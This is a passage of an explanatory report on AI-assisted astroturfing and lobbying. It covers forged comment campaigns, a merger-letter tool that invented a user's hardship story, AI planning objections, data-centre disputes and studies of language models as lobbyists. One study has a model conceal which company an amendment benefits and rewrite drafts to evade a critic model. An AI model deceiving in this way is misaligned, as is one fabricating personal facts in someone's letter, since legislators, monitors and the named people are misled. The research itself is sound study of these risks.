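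Ten denials are better evidence of false attribution than three, especially since the ten came from a much smaller campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, puts the number of letters at 85 or more. If it was exactly 85 and the ten are among them, at least about 12 percent were false. How many senders the Chronicle tried to reach and how many confirmed their letters are unknown, so neither figure gives an upper limit.

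The letters asked for more study of what the rules would cost homeowners. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Bay Area Council claimed victory. As in the South Coast case, it is hard to tell how much the letters contributed to the outcome, because the rising cost to homeowners is a serious objection whoever makes it.

Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Green's article describes Chevron as helping to back an AI campaign, but the disclosures don't establish this. The council would not say what the payment was for, and Chevron did not respond. The payment also came after the emails that residents disowned, since Takemura dates the emails to 2025 and the newspaper published the residents' denials in March. It may have supported the council's later lobbying against the rules, or something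 else.

Sierra Club (2026) and other groups asked Bonta and three local district attorneys to investigate the Speak4 campaign too. The air district has indicated it may replace its email address for comments with a website, which would let it check senders as comments arrive.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina received CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and wrote back to the constituents named as the senders. Those people had not sent the messages and did not know what the commissioners were talking about, according to a 2025 E&E News report that Takemura cites. The cases are few, and CiviClick's general denial of sending anything without consent covers them. But the constituents are harder to dismiss as a self-selected group with a grievance, because they were responding to a letter from their own representative, who was not looking for fraud.

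If those denials are accurate, whoever arranged these campaigns made the same mistake as the contractors in 2009 and 2017, possibly without using AI.

### The Paramount merger letters

Influent's software raises a different problem, because it works with people who have agreed to take part. In July 2026 Bonta and the attorneys general of 11 other states sued to stop Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN and a major film studio. *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) called the deal the largest merger in Hollywood history. Later that month the companies agreed not to merge until June 2027 or a court ruling, whichever came first. An elected official decides whether to settle such a lawsuit, and people can lobby him about it as they would about legislation.

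In August, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to write to Bonta and warning that Paramount might leave California and take thousands of jobs with it unless he settled. The Intercept (2026) found that the group had existed only since June, when it incorporated in Washington.

Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposed the merger, tried the group's website on 20 August and described the result in The Contrarian. The site suggested that she write about a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She instead typed, "Thank you AG Bonta for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs." Moments later, she says, a draft in her name appeared in her email. The draft described a time when finding steady work had felt impossible, though she had written nothing about such a time, and ended by urging Bonta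 to drop his opposition to the merger. The software had not sent the letter, and she could still have changed or deleted it.

Antell's account is one person's, though she says she took a screenshot of what she typed. She was also a committed opponent who went to the site expecting to find something wrong. Tanner Kelly, who founded Influent and co-founded Neighbors for Strong Communities, told her that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given a contrary answer to see how the system would react.

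He did not dispute what had happened, however. In The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, Antell quotes him admitting that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened". He told her that the group had strengthened its safeguards against the system inventing or inferring personal details, and maintained that thousands of real Californians had taken part. When she next tried the survey, it had closed. Neighbors for Strong Communities had not posted any notice asking earlier participants to check their letters, so it is impossible to tell whether her draft was a rare error.

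Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their own stories. That may be a fair description for a supporter of the merger who had lost a job and answered the site's questions honestly, but Antell received a story she had not told. The safeguard Kelly described would deal with the invented memory, but it is unclear from his comments, as she reports them, whether an opponent of the merger could ever have got a letter opposing it. He also told her that the group was an advocacy organisation and took clear positions.

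An earlier campaign suggests that the group's software may have been designed to favour one side. In Knoxville, Tennessee, the group contacted residents about an ordinance to remove surveillance cameras made by Flock. One resident alleged that if people's answers supported the cameras, the website sent the county commission a message in their name. People who opposed the cameras or were undecided apparently did not get the option. The allegation is second-hand and comes from someone on the other side of the dispute, and Antell does not report a reply to it.

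The sponsor of the merger campaign is unknown. Kelly says the group operates independently of Paramount but will not name its funders. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* reports that the group denies being directly funded by Paramount, which leaves open the possibility of indirect funding. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the texts, and Paramount had not commented when Antell first wrote.

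### Forged names and borrowed words

Using someone's name without permission is the easier of the two deceptions to detect, because an official can ask the supposed sender, and one clear denial discredits the letter. Most people didn't answer the South Coast survey's email, but even that poor check turned up denials.

A letter that someone sent willingly will pass this test. Suppose a merger supporter received a draft with the same invented memory as Antell's, skimmed it and sent it. If Bonta's office called to ask whether the letter was hers, she would truthfully say yes. His staff would learn that the memory was false only if they asked her about the hard times she had described, which would be an odd way to treat a voter who has written for help. Detection software, which also flags honest letters, would not help either. The best evidence would come from comparing what people typed with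 what the software gave them, but normally only the vendor has both.

Forging names is also easier to outlaw, because the test is simply whether the named person agreed to send the message. New York used that test against the lead generators in 2021 without having to decide how anyone had written the comments. California's 2026 law on AI and public participation also forbids some kinds of impersonation.

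A law against supplying words to people who willingly use them is much harder to write. Campaigners have long handed out form letters that already state a conclusion, and people don't generally consider a petition fraudulent because the organiser wrote it. A ban on software that proposes an argument would also cover these practices, and would probably conflict with the First Amendment.

The invented memory differs from a prewritten argument because it is offered as evidence. Bonta's staff can check a form letter's prediction of job losses against other sources, but a constituent who writes that she remembers being out of work is asking them to trust her about her own life. If the memory is false, she has made the false statement, even though the software invented it and she may not have noticed. Prosecuting her would be unfair and would scare other people away from writing.

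A narrower rule could put the duty on the vendor instead. It could forbid the vendor's software from adding facts about a user's life that the user did not provide, and require the vendor to keep the user's answers and the approved letter. It could also require the vendor to state on its website, before asking users about their experiences, which side the letters will support and who is paying for them. An opponent like Antell would then know not to use the site, and a supporter could still get help with the wording.

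## AI-written objections in planning and zoning

The heater rules in Los Angeles affected 17 million people, but an application to build a few dozen homes may interest only the surrounding streets, so a handful of residents with a language model can write most of the comments the council receives on it. According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, English planning officers cannot ignore objections just because a machine wrote them, and must read and record even those with no planning merit. Paul Smith, who writes the Longwall newsletter, promotes land for development, so he has an interest in quicker approvals.

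Delay also costs developers money, because they often pay interest on a loan, or for an option to buy the site, while they wait for a decision. An objection that would never persuade the council can still help defeat a project if it takes long enough to answer.

### What Objector sells

Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* describes Objector, a British website launched at the end of 2025. The site's software analyses a planning application and ranks the possible objections by their likely impact. If it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a "planning objection toolkit" of letters, reports, video and speeches. People fighting larger developments can buy a bespoke service. Objector runs two AI systems at once and combines their results, which its creators claim limits errors. Cross-checking should catch a mistake that only one system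 makes, but may miss one that both make.

The main argument for the service is fairness. In *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, Duck (2026), a property lawyer, points out that developers have always had professional consultants and most residents have not. Duck adds that developers now use AI too, for planning statements, heritage assessments and financial reports. A resident may be worried mainly about the value of her house, which the council must ignore. The tool could tell her that road safety counts and which local policy covers it, which could help her more than any number of extra signatures.

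Iain Gilbey, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warns that unregulated use of AI could lead to appeals and legal challenges. His colleague Robbie Owen expects it to add paperwork to the six-month examinations of big infrastructure projects, which are already overburdened. *AI In Planning Casework*, by the planning lawyer Haycock (2026), reports that AI-assisted submissions from the public are invariably very long and contain factual errors. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, says in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that some cite policies or court cases that do not exist. If a council relied on an invented precedent to refuse permission, the developer would have good reason to appeal, and the residents who objected could see the refusal overturned.

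None of these sources links an invented citation to Objector specifically. Many residents use a general chatbot instead, and Smith reports that they share prompting tips in Facebook groups.

### When a resident's letter would become astroturfing

A neighbour who pays £45 for an AI-written objection to the flats next door is not astroturfing, because she is not acting for a hidden sponsor. The council knows whose objection it is, even if it doesn't know that AI drafted it.

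A resident who uses AI to write an objection may end up raising concerns she had not thought of. Smith describes an objector to a scheme for 160 homes who accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a first draft, the objector asked, "is there anything else you could add". ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development, none of which the objector had mentioned. Flood risk may be a good reason to refuse permission whoever thinks of it, but an officer who read only the finished letter would have learned little about what worried the objector.

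The same letters would become astroturfing if someone else secretly organised them. For example, a supermarket might try to keep out a rival by secretly spending £9,000 on toolkits for 200 sincere opponents of the new shop.

Similar wording would not show that the supermarket was behind the letters. It exposed many of the fake net neutrality comments in 2017, but neighbours who separately use the same software may also produce similar letters. Duck says officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters. To identify a sponsor, the council would need to know who had paid.

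Volume alone doesn't prove deception either. Smith cites a Midlands application that drew more than 500 emails from a single resident, all apparently AI-written, including a 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement. These emails heavily burden the council, but the resident did not pose as multiple people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that automatically sends a user's objection to every project under review. This doesn't match Pinsent Masons' account of Objector, in which the service analyses one application and sells the user documents. If a service did object to every project automatically, its users would be objecting to schemes they had never looked at.

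### How much time the letters take

No public body appears to have published a count of AI-written planning objections, the officer hours they take up or the decisions they have changed. The available evidence consists of estimates and anecdotes, some from people in the property business.

Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, an association of council lawyers, gives the broadest estimate. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes her as saying that complaints to councils, including planning objections, used to be about two pages long and are now mostly around ten times longer. Councils get no extra money when complaints increase.

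Suppose 100 people each send two pages about a contested application, and an officer takes two minutes to read a page. Reading everything would take just under seven hours. At 20 pages each, it would take about 67 hours, or nine working days. Checking whether the cited cases exist would take more time. The officer can skim, but may then miss a point that matters.

### Software for planning officers

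The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is also funding AI for councils. One tool, PlanAI, summarises replies to public consultations. Researchers at the University of Liverpool developed it with the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that in a trial on three consultations about planning guidance, analysis time fell from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

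Five more authorities then tried it, and MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports savings of around 90 percent, but only for one part of the job. Some authorities spent two or three weeks removing personal details, formatting the replies and rerunning the software until the output was usable. In Greenwich, which had received 3,000 comments, the tool linked some of them to the wrong policies. Some early summaries did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by only a few. In Greater Cambridge, about 5 percent of respondents to a recent consultation chose not to have AI summarise their replies, so staff analysed those by hand.

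Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty are developing the second tool, a prototype for processing planning applications. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) puts the contract with Google at £8.2 million. The software sorts applications, finds the relevant policies and gives the officer an initial assessment. Officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing it in May 2026. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says the aim is to cut the time for a householder application from eight weeks to four, and that a human officer will always be involved in the decision. A wider rollout in 2027 would depend on the test results.

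Duck notes that the Financial Times presented this prototype as a counter to the flood of AI-generated objections, but it can help only indirectly. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*, householder applications, for things like loft conversions and extensions, make up nearly 70 percent of the total. The floods Smith describes involve new housing developments. Processing householder applications faster would give officers more time for those cases, but it would not shorten the objections.

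Officials are also asking people to declare their use of AI. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals and examines national infrastructure projects, introduced guidance in 2024 and revised it in September 2026. Haycock explains that anyone submitting evidence should now say what they used AI for and what they checked, and take responsibility for its accuracy. Someone who uses AI improperly may have to pay another party's costs. In a Wiltshire appeal that Smith cites, an inspector had "serious concerns" that an objector had used AI without declaring it. He pointed to the document's odd layout and phrasing, and to how much work it would have taken even an experienced planning consultant.

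The Inspectorate's guidance does not cover ordinary applications to councils, although Smith wants the government to extend it to include them. Some councils have their own rules. Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications* reports that North Norfolk requires applicants to declare any AI-generated documents or images, but not the use of a spellchecker.

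The Planning Advisory Service has written guidelines for AI platforms to follow. It recommends 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an application and tells platforms not to invent case law or encourage automated mass submissions. A chatbot that followed the guidelines would save everyone time, but developers are not obliged to make their chatbots follow them.

### If both sides automate

Evans's estimate and the ministry's cancel out. If objections become ten times as long and software saves 90 percent of the reading time, the officer spends as long reading as before, and the council also pays for a licence. The two figures describe different documents, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the tools may only offset the extra reading.

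Software that groups similar letters makes extra copies less useful, so objectors would probably adapt by using language models to produce a greater number of different arguments. An officer still has to check whether each argument is true, and a summary doesn't help much with that. If a council misses a valid point because its software left it out, the council has still failed to consider that point and may have to defend the omission in court.

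Planning applications are getting longer too. North Norfolk warns that "AI-driven bulking" makes it harder for councils to reach decisions and for the public to take part. A resident facing several hundred pages of AI-assisted reports has good reason to use AI to read them, and perhaps to write the reply.

Residents who could never afford a consultant would keep some of their gain, because using AI doesn't make a sound objection less valid. Opponents who mainly want delay would also benefit for as long as people have to do the checking. Software companies would benefit too. One supplier on the government's Digital Marketplace charges £4,300 a year for AI analysis of consultations, about the price of 95 Objector toolkits. The person most likely to lose is someone who writes half a page about a junction she uses every day, since a summary may reduce it to one more comment about traffic. The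 Inspectorate's guidance requires councils and applicants who summarise comments with AI to provide the originals as well, but that helps her only if somebody reads them.

Smith suggests asking residents structured questions, or polling a representative sample of them. A poll would measure local opinion better than letters do, and nobody could change the result by sending more text. But it would be more likely than letters to miss a fact about a site that only one neighbour knows, so councils would still need to let people write in.

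### Why AI companies need planning permission

In disputes over data centres, the applicants are AI companies and their suppliers. AI companies train and run their models in these buildings, which need a lot of land and electricity. UW-Madison Extension (2026) lists a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that will need 2,000 megawatts, and one by the developer Vantage in Port Washington that will need 902. It expects developers to favour places near existing high-voltage lines, which limits their choice of sites.

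A small town can hold up a company with billions of dollars to spend. *The Code Words That Mean A Data Center Could Be Coming*, an article in a campaigner's newsletter, The Brockovich Report, explains that most local zoning codes have no category for data centres, so developers often ask to rezone farmland or try to fit into an existing industrial category. In Ashville, Ohio, the applicant for a $450 million project used a residential permit form with boxes for "pool", "shed" and "porch", and ticked "Other".

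Procedural mistakes can also stop a project. Brockovich writes that the Digital Gateway in Virginia, a plan for 37 buildings on 2,100 acres, collapsed because the county had not spaced its newspaper notices of the public hearing as the law required. She also cites reports that opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Anyone who wants to expand AI systems needs these local approvals, as would an AI system seeking more computing power for itself.

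### Hidden support for data centres

The clearest case of apparent false attribution comes from Coweta, Oklahoma, where Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data centre called Project Atlas. The vice mayor received an email supporting the project and contacted the resident named as the sender, who said he had not written it and opposed the project. Blaze Media's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse* (2026), an opinion column, says a local television station confirmed this with the resident. Darren Blanchard, a farmer who campaigned against the project, obtained nearly 300 almost identical emails through a public records request. He says one was in the name of a council member's dead relative.

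Blanchard believes that someone impersonated all of the nearly 300 people. Outsiders cannot check this because the city blacked out the names before releasing the emails. Nobody has publicly identified the sender or shown that AI wrote the text. KJRH's *'Unsubstantiated'* reports that a police investigation found no crimes, but that investigation concerned allegations against city leaders, such as bribery, rather than the source of the emails.

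The project failed despite the emails. City commissioners had voted 4–1 against rezoning in January 2026, according to the Tulsa Flyer, and Beale withdrew its application in March, before the city council voted.

In Wisconsin, somebody has been recruiting people to praise the Port Washington site, which Vantage is building for OpenAI and Oracle. Kertscher (2026), in *Manufactured consent*, interviewed Charles Rathmann, a software analyst who said a former Republican legislative aide approached him in September about writing paid social media posts. Rathmann would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he declined, partly because the posts would not be labelled as paid. The former aide did not respond to Kertscher's messages, and Vantage declined an interview. It is unclear who was paying. Construction had already started, so the posts were presumably meant to influence public opinion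 more than any particular permit.

Promoters of Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle data centre in New Mexico, have also looked for local people to speak in its favour. KANW's *Firm behind New Mexico Medicaid campaign recruits influencers to promote Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that a marketing firm called Xomad emailed social media personalities in the state to offer them paid work promoting the project. This is a lawful and familiar form of advertising when the influencer discloses the payment.

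*Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports a more serious allegation about the same project. Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the county commission, says a man who introduced himself as a community organiser recruited people to speak in favour of Project Jupiter. She later learned that he worked for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies behind it. Others say he spoke at commission meetings without mentioning his employer. BorderPlex did not respond to a request for comment. If these accounts are accurate, he was a human intermediary, but nobody has claimed that he paid speakers the way Entergy's contractors did in New Orleans.

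Jackson and Totoni also describe industry groups with local-sounding names. Virginia Connects spent roughly $700,000 in a year on mailers, texts and other outreach about the benefits of data centres. Its tax filing names the head of the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, as its principal officer. Similar groups have appeared in Texas, Indiana, Ohio and other states. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, says the groups represent companies and others with a stake in data centres and exist to educate communities. A Virginia resident who received a mailer could discover the connection by looking up the tax filing, but would be unlikely to do so.

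### Claims about the opponents

Data-centre supporters make similar accusations against the other side. The best-documented case involves China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI banned, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), the users posed as Americans on social media and probably worked for a Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients. OpenAI found that the posts had attracted little attention and that the debate predated them. These findings are more credible because OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming foreigners for opposition to data centres.

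Some investors go further and claim that China is paying local activists. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a huge data centre in Utah, accused a non-profit and a political consultancy there of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and Michigan Public found that the non-profit's 2024 income of about $200,000 was in line with the previous decade. Researchers at Clemson University who track foreign influence campaigns have found little sign of a coordinated Chinese effort. Ordinary opposition is enough to explain the protests, since 71 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed data centres in their communities. O'Leary eventually agreed to cut his project to a quarter of its original size.

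In Mason, Michigan, the suspected organisers were local. John Vercher, a city councillor, questioned whether opposition to a possible data centre was really a grassroots movement. WKAR's *Tensions boil over amid astroturfing claim in Mason data center debate* (2026) reports that people who had held positions in the local Republican Party helped run one of the two main opposition groups. Each group listed the other as its main financial backer, which makes it hard to tell where the money came from. But political experience doesn't make someone a front for a hidden sponsor. Dan Wholihan, the treasurer, replied that the opposition was bipartisan and that Vercher was avoiding the issue.

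None of these American cases shows that AI wrote comments sent to a planning board. The Chinese accounts did use AI, but they posted on social media.

Developers may also have less need for public comments if they can influence the rules while they are being drafted. In Coweta County, Georgia, officials were drafting an ordinance on data centres while two companies sought permission to build a large one, Project Sail. DeSmog's *Data Center Lobbyists Clear the Way for Mega-Projects in Rural Georgia* (2025) concluded from public records that lobbyists and company representatives had persuaded officials to weaken the draft. The county administrator, Michael Fouts, denied that there had been any meeting with developers about the ordinance. In DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026), Prologis, one of the two companies, called its involvement customary and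 said it had hired no lobbyists in the county.

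## Language models as lobbyists

DeSmog's account of Coweta County describes ordinary lobbying, in which company representatives ask officials to change a draft. This kind of lobbying doesn't require a show of public support. A lobbyist watches for proposals that could affect her client, works out what each would do to the client's business, and drafts changes. She decides which officials to approach, tries to persuade them, and stays on good terms so that they take her next call.

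Researchers have tested language models on the monitoring, analysis and drafting involved in lobbying. They have also found that models are very good at persuading strangers by text. There is much less evidence that a model can pick the right official or maintain a relationship with one.

### Finding the bills that matter to a client

Much of the work of monitoring legislation is sorting bills. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sorted congressional bills by policy area, with up to 83 percent accuracy when people worked alongside them. But sorting by topic only narrows the list of bills to review, since a health bill may matter a great deal to one drug company and not at all to another.

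In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a model could judge if a bill could affect a company. He gave the model the bill's official title, subjects and summary, along with the company's description of its business from its annual filing with the securities regulator. The model had to give an answer, explain its reasoning and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Nay compared its answers with the correct ones for 485 pairs of bills and companies.

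Most of the pairs were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 70.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's newest GPT-3 model, released in November 2022, was right 75.1 percent of the time, and its immediate predecessor was right 52.2 percent of the time.

The better model classified about 20 more of the 485 pairs correctly than the baseline did. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, roughly as large as the model's lead. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of usefulness here. A program that labels every pair irrelevant is worthless to a lobbyist, who would want to know how many of the roughly 140 relevant pairs the model found.

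Nay's description of the model as relatively well calibrated is generous. Its stated confidence was above 90 percent on 433 of the pairs, but it was right on only 79 percent of those. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, because the same figures imply that it was right on only about 40 percent of the rest.

For each bill it classified as relevant, the model also wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill that would have required the government to negotiate drug prices and allowed it to license competitors if the talks failed. The model wrote that Alkermes supported the bill, including the licensing, which a drug company's lobbyist would not have done.

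Nay then reminded the model that the company wanted higher profits and generally disliked regulation, and told it to pretend that the company had broader reasons for changes that would help it. The new letter still praised the bill but, unlike the first, asked the government to consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing when it negotiated. This would tend to raise prices, but the letter's stated reasons were fairness and future research.

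These results are now mainly of historical interest. Nay used summaries because the models of the time could not process long documents, and he expected much higher accuracy with more information about the bill and especially the company. A current model can read a whole bill and a company's internal papers. It is unclear how many lobbying firms were using such tools in early 2023. Nay wrote in January that AI was already helping lobbyists with a small part of their daily work, but an essay published two months later called corporate use of it hypothetical.

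### Legal changes too small to notice

*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023) concerns *microlegislation*, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in unexpected ways. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that senators had turned some lobbyists' comments directly into amendments. An amendment was also more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to particular senators on the committee.

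A bill can help both the public and a company. In 2013 Massachusetts legislators considered a bill to restrict the commercial use of data about schoolchildren. Many privacy advocates liked the bill. According to Sanders and Schneier, Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for it in order to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

Such a change may need only a few words. Suppose a state bill offers a $200 rebate on leaf blowers no louder than 65 decibels at 50 feet, and five manufacturers each sell one machine that qualifies. An amendment adds the words "and no louder than 85 decibels at the operator's ear", and only one of the five passes both tests. If buyers claim 30,000 rebates a year, the amendment steers $6 million a year of public money to customers of one firm. It also has a respectable purpose, since gardeners do lose their hearing. A legislator would have to know the specifications of all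 five machines to see which firm gained.

Sanders and Schneier divide the search for such changes into three jobs. A language model would write many possible amendments and predict whether a reader would notice what each one did. An economic model would estimate how much each amendment was worth to the client. In the leaf blower case, it would check every plausible test and threshold against the five machines. A third program would treat legislators, donors and interest groups as a network, and use past votes and contributions to work out whom to approach and how.

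Language models were already doing something close to the first job in 2023. The second was harder, because a program has to turn legal wording into numbers that an economic model can use. Sanders and Schneier considered full-scale use of the third theoretical but plausible. The main support for it comes from McKay's findings, which suggest that whether an amendment succeeds is partly predictable. Sanders and Schneier thought people would still have to gain access to legislators and supply campaign money. They therefore expected AI to help those who were already rich and well connected, and to let them lobby many state and local legislatures at once.

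The proposed remedies are shorter bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and a rule that lobbyists publish what they asked for within a few days of a meeting. These would also work against human lobbyists. North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, so the public might learn of a request long after the vote.

### One model hides the beneficiary and another looks for it

In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), including Nay, tested whether a model could draft an amendment that favoured a company without revealing which one. Their dataset, LobbyLens, matches each of 936 short congressional bills with 4 to 12 companies it might affect, for a total of 4,439 pairs.

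In each trial, a "lobbyist" model drafted an amendment with an innocent stated purpose that would secretly benefit one of the companies. A "critic" model then read the amendment and a description of every company on the bill's list, and ranked the companies by how much they stood to gain. If the critic put the right company first, it explained its reasoning, and the lobbyist used the explanation to rewrite the amendment, up to twice.

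The researchers use an invented firm, Happyheart Corp, as an example. The lobbyist's initial amendment directs research money to cardiovascular disease, and the critic names Happyheart. The lobbyist then replaces "cardiovascular disease" with "regenerative medicines", which Happyheart also develops for heart patients, and the critic no longer identifies the company.

The experiments used open models from three families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the same model played both parts, the critic caught 43 to 84 percent of first drafts, compared with the 21 percent that random guessing would have caught. Rewriting the drafts reduced the share caught by 14 to 42 percentage points.

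| Qwen 72B, the largest model, in both parts | First draft | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Critic names the right company | 83.7% | 41.3% |
| Amendment delivers the intended benefit | 96.1% | 83.5% |

Part of that fall comes from the test's design, because a trial ended as soon as the critic failed and extra attempts could only lower its score. But if each draft had carried an independent 84 percent chance of detection, the critic would have caught about 59 percent of the lobbyists all three times. It caught 41 percent, so the rewriting must have helped them avoid detection.

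The researchers instructed the model to conceal the benefit. When they left out that instruction with a mid-sized model, the critic's success on first drafts rose from 62 to 78 percent. The experiment therefore measures how well a model conceals something when an operator asks it to, and gives little indication of whether it would do so unprompted.

A language model also judged whether each amendment delivered its benefit. Ten people checked 100 examples and largely agreed with the model, finding the benefit in 90.4 percent of first drafts compared with the model's 91.0 percent. They judged 82.6 percent of the planned benefits substantial. When two people assessed the same example, they agreed about three-quarters of the time, so the human check was somewhat rough.

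Nobody asked these people to identify the hidden company, which is the task that matters for legislation. A legislative lawyer might do better or worse than the critic. Unlike the critic, she would not have a short list that included the right answer, and she might not suspect anything. But a rival leaf blower manufacturer would see the problem at once. Some of the critic's failures may also not be due to deception, because some amendments may really have helped another company more.

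Dogra and colleagues also point out that several states whose bills produced the most deception, such as North Dakota and New Mexico, have less professional legislatures. This is probably a coincidence, because the bills were federal, sorted by the state they came from, and the state legislatures had no part in them.

A legislature could use its own critic model to screen amendments. The results suggest that it would catch careless drafting, especially if it were a large model. But a lobbyist with a copy of the same critic could practise against it before submitting anything, roughly as the lobbyist model did.

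### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI systems can persuade people comes from Britain. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. They released the first version of the paper in June 2026 and surveyed the participants again in September.

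In three of the experiments, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them incentives to do well. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

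| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, though this may have been chance.

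The coached debaters' main disadvantage was speed. The AI systems replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which partners were giving them false information.

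In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Talking to one of them raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered the survey in September, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

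*This House Debates AI*, an earlier comparison, found a much smaller gap. Researchers entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2 percent of the debates and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, and they measured whether the AI changed the British participants' own minds, whereas independent judges rated the formal debates.

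### Why an official is harder to persuade

Most differences between a legislator and a paid survey participant should weaken the effect. A legislator is unlikely to spend 14 minutes typing messages to a stranger. She is more likely to read a page that a lobbyist has had a week to prepare, so speed matters much less. The British experiment also barred people from pasting in prepared text, which human lobbyists can use.

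A legislative office also hears from the other side. Nobody answered the AI's 37 claims during the experiment, but in a legislature an opponent could use each false one to embarrass whoever relied on it. A lobbyist who misleads an office may lose her access to it, so filling a conversation with unchecked claims would be risky if she needs that office next year. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

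If the vote is the next day, it matters less that the effect of persuasion fades. But many bills take months, and a legislator persuaded by a conversation in February may have returned to their earlier view by June.

Field experiments suggest that good information is not enough to win legislators' support. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two American states. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about bills that would help veterans. A legislative staff member gave other legislators the same information. The researchers measured whether the legislators publicly co-sponsored the bills.

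| Who briefed the legislators | Share of bills co-sponsored |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The campaigner | 13.5% |
| The staff member | 26.7% |

The staff member happened to be assigned more popular bills. After adjusting for that, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at about 4 percentage points and found no measurable effect for the campaigner. They concluded that legislators are cautious about information from a lobbyist.

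The other three experiments tested emailed briefings from a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association. The briefings had no measurable effect either, but this is weaker evidence because the outcome was whether legislators posted support on Twitter, which no more than 3.4 percent did in any group. The bills in the first experiment had already been drafted, so the results don't rule out influence at the drafting stage, where microlegislation would enter.

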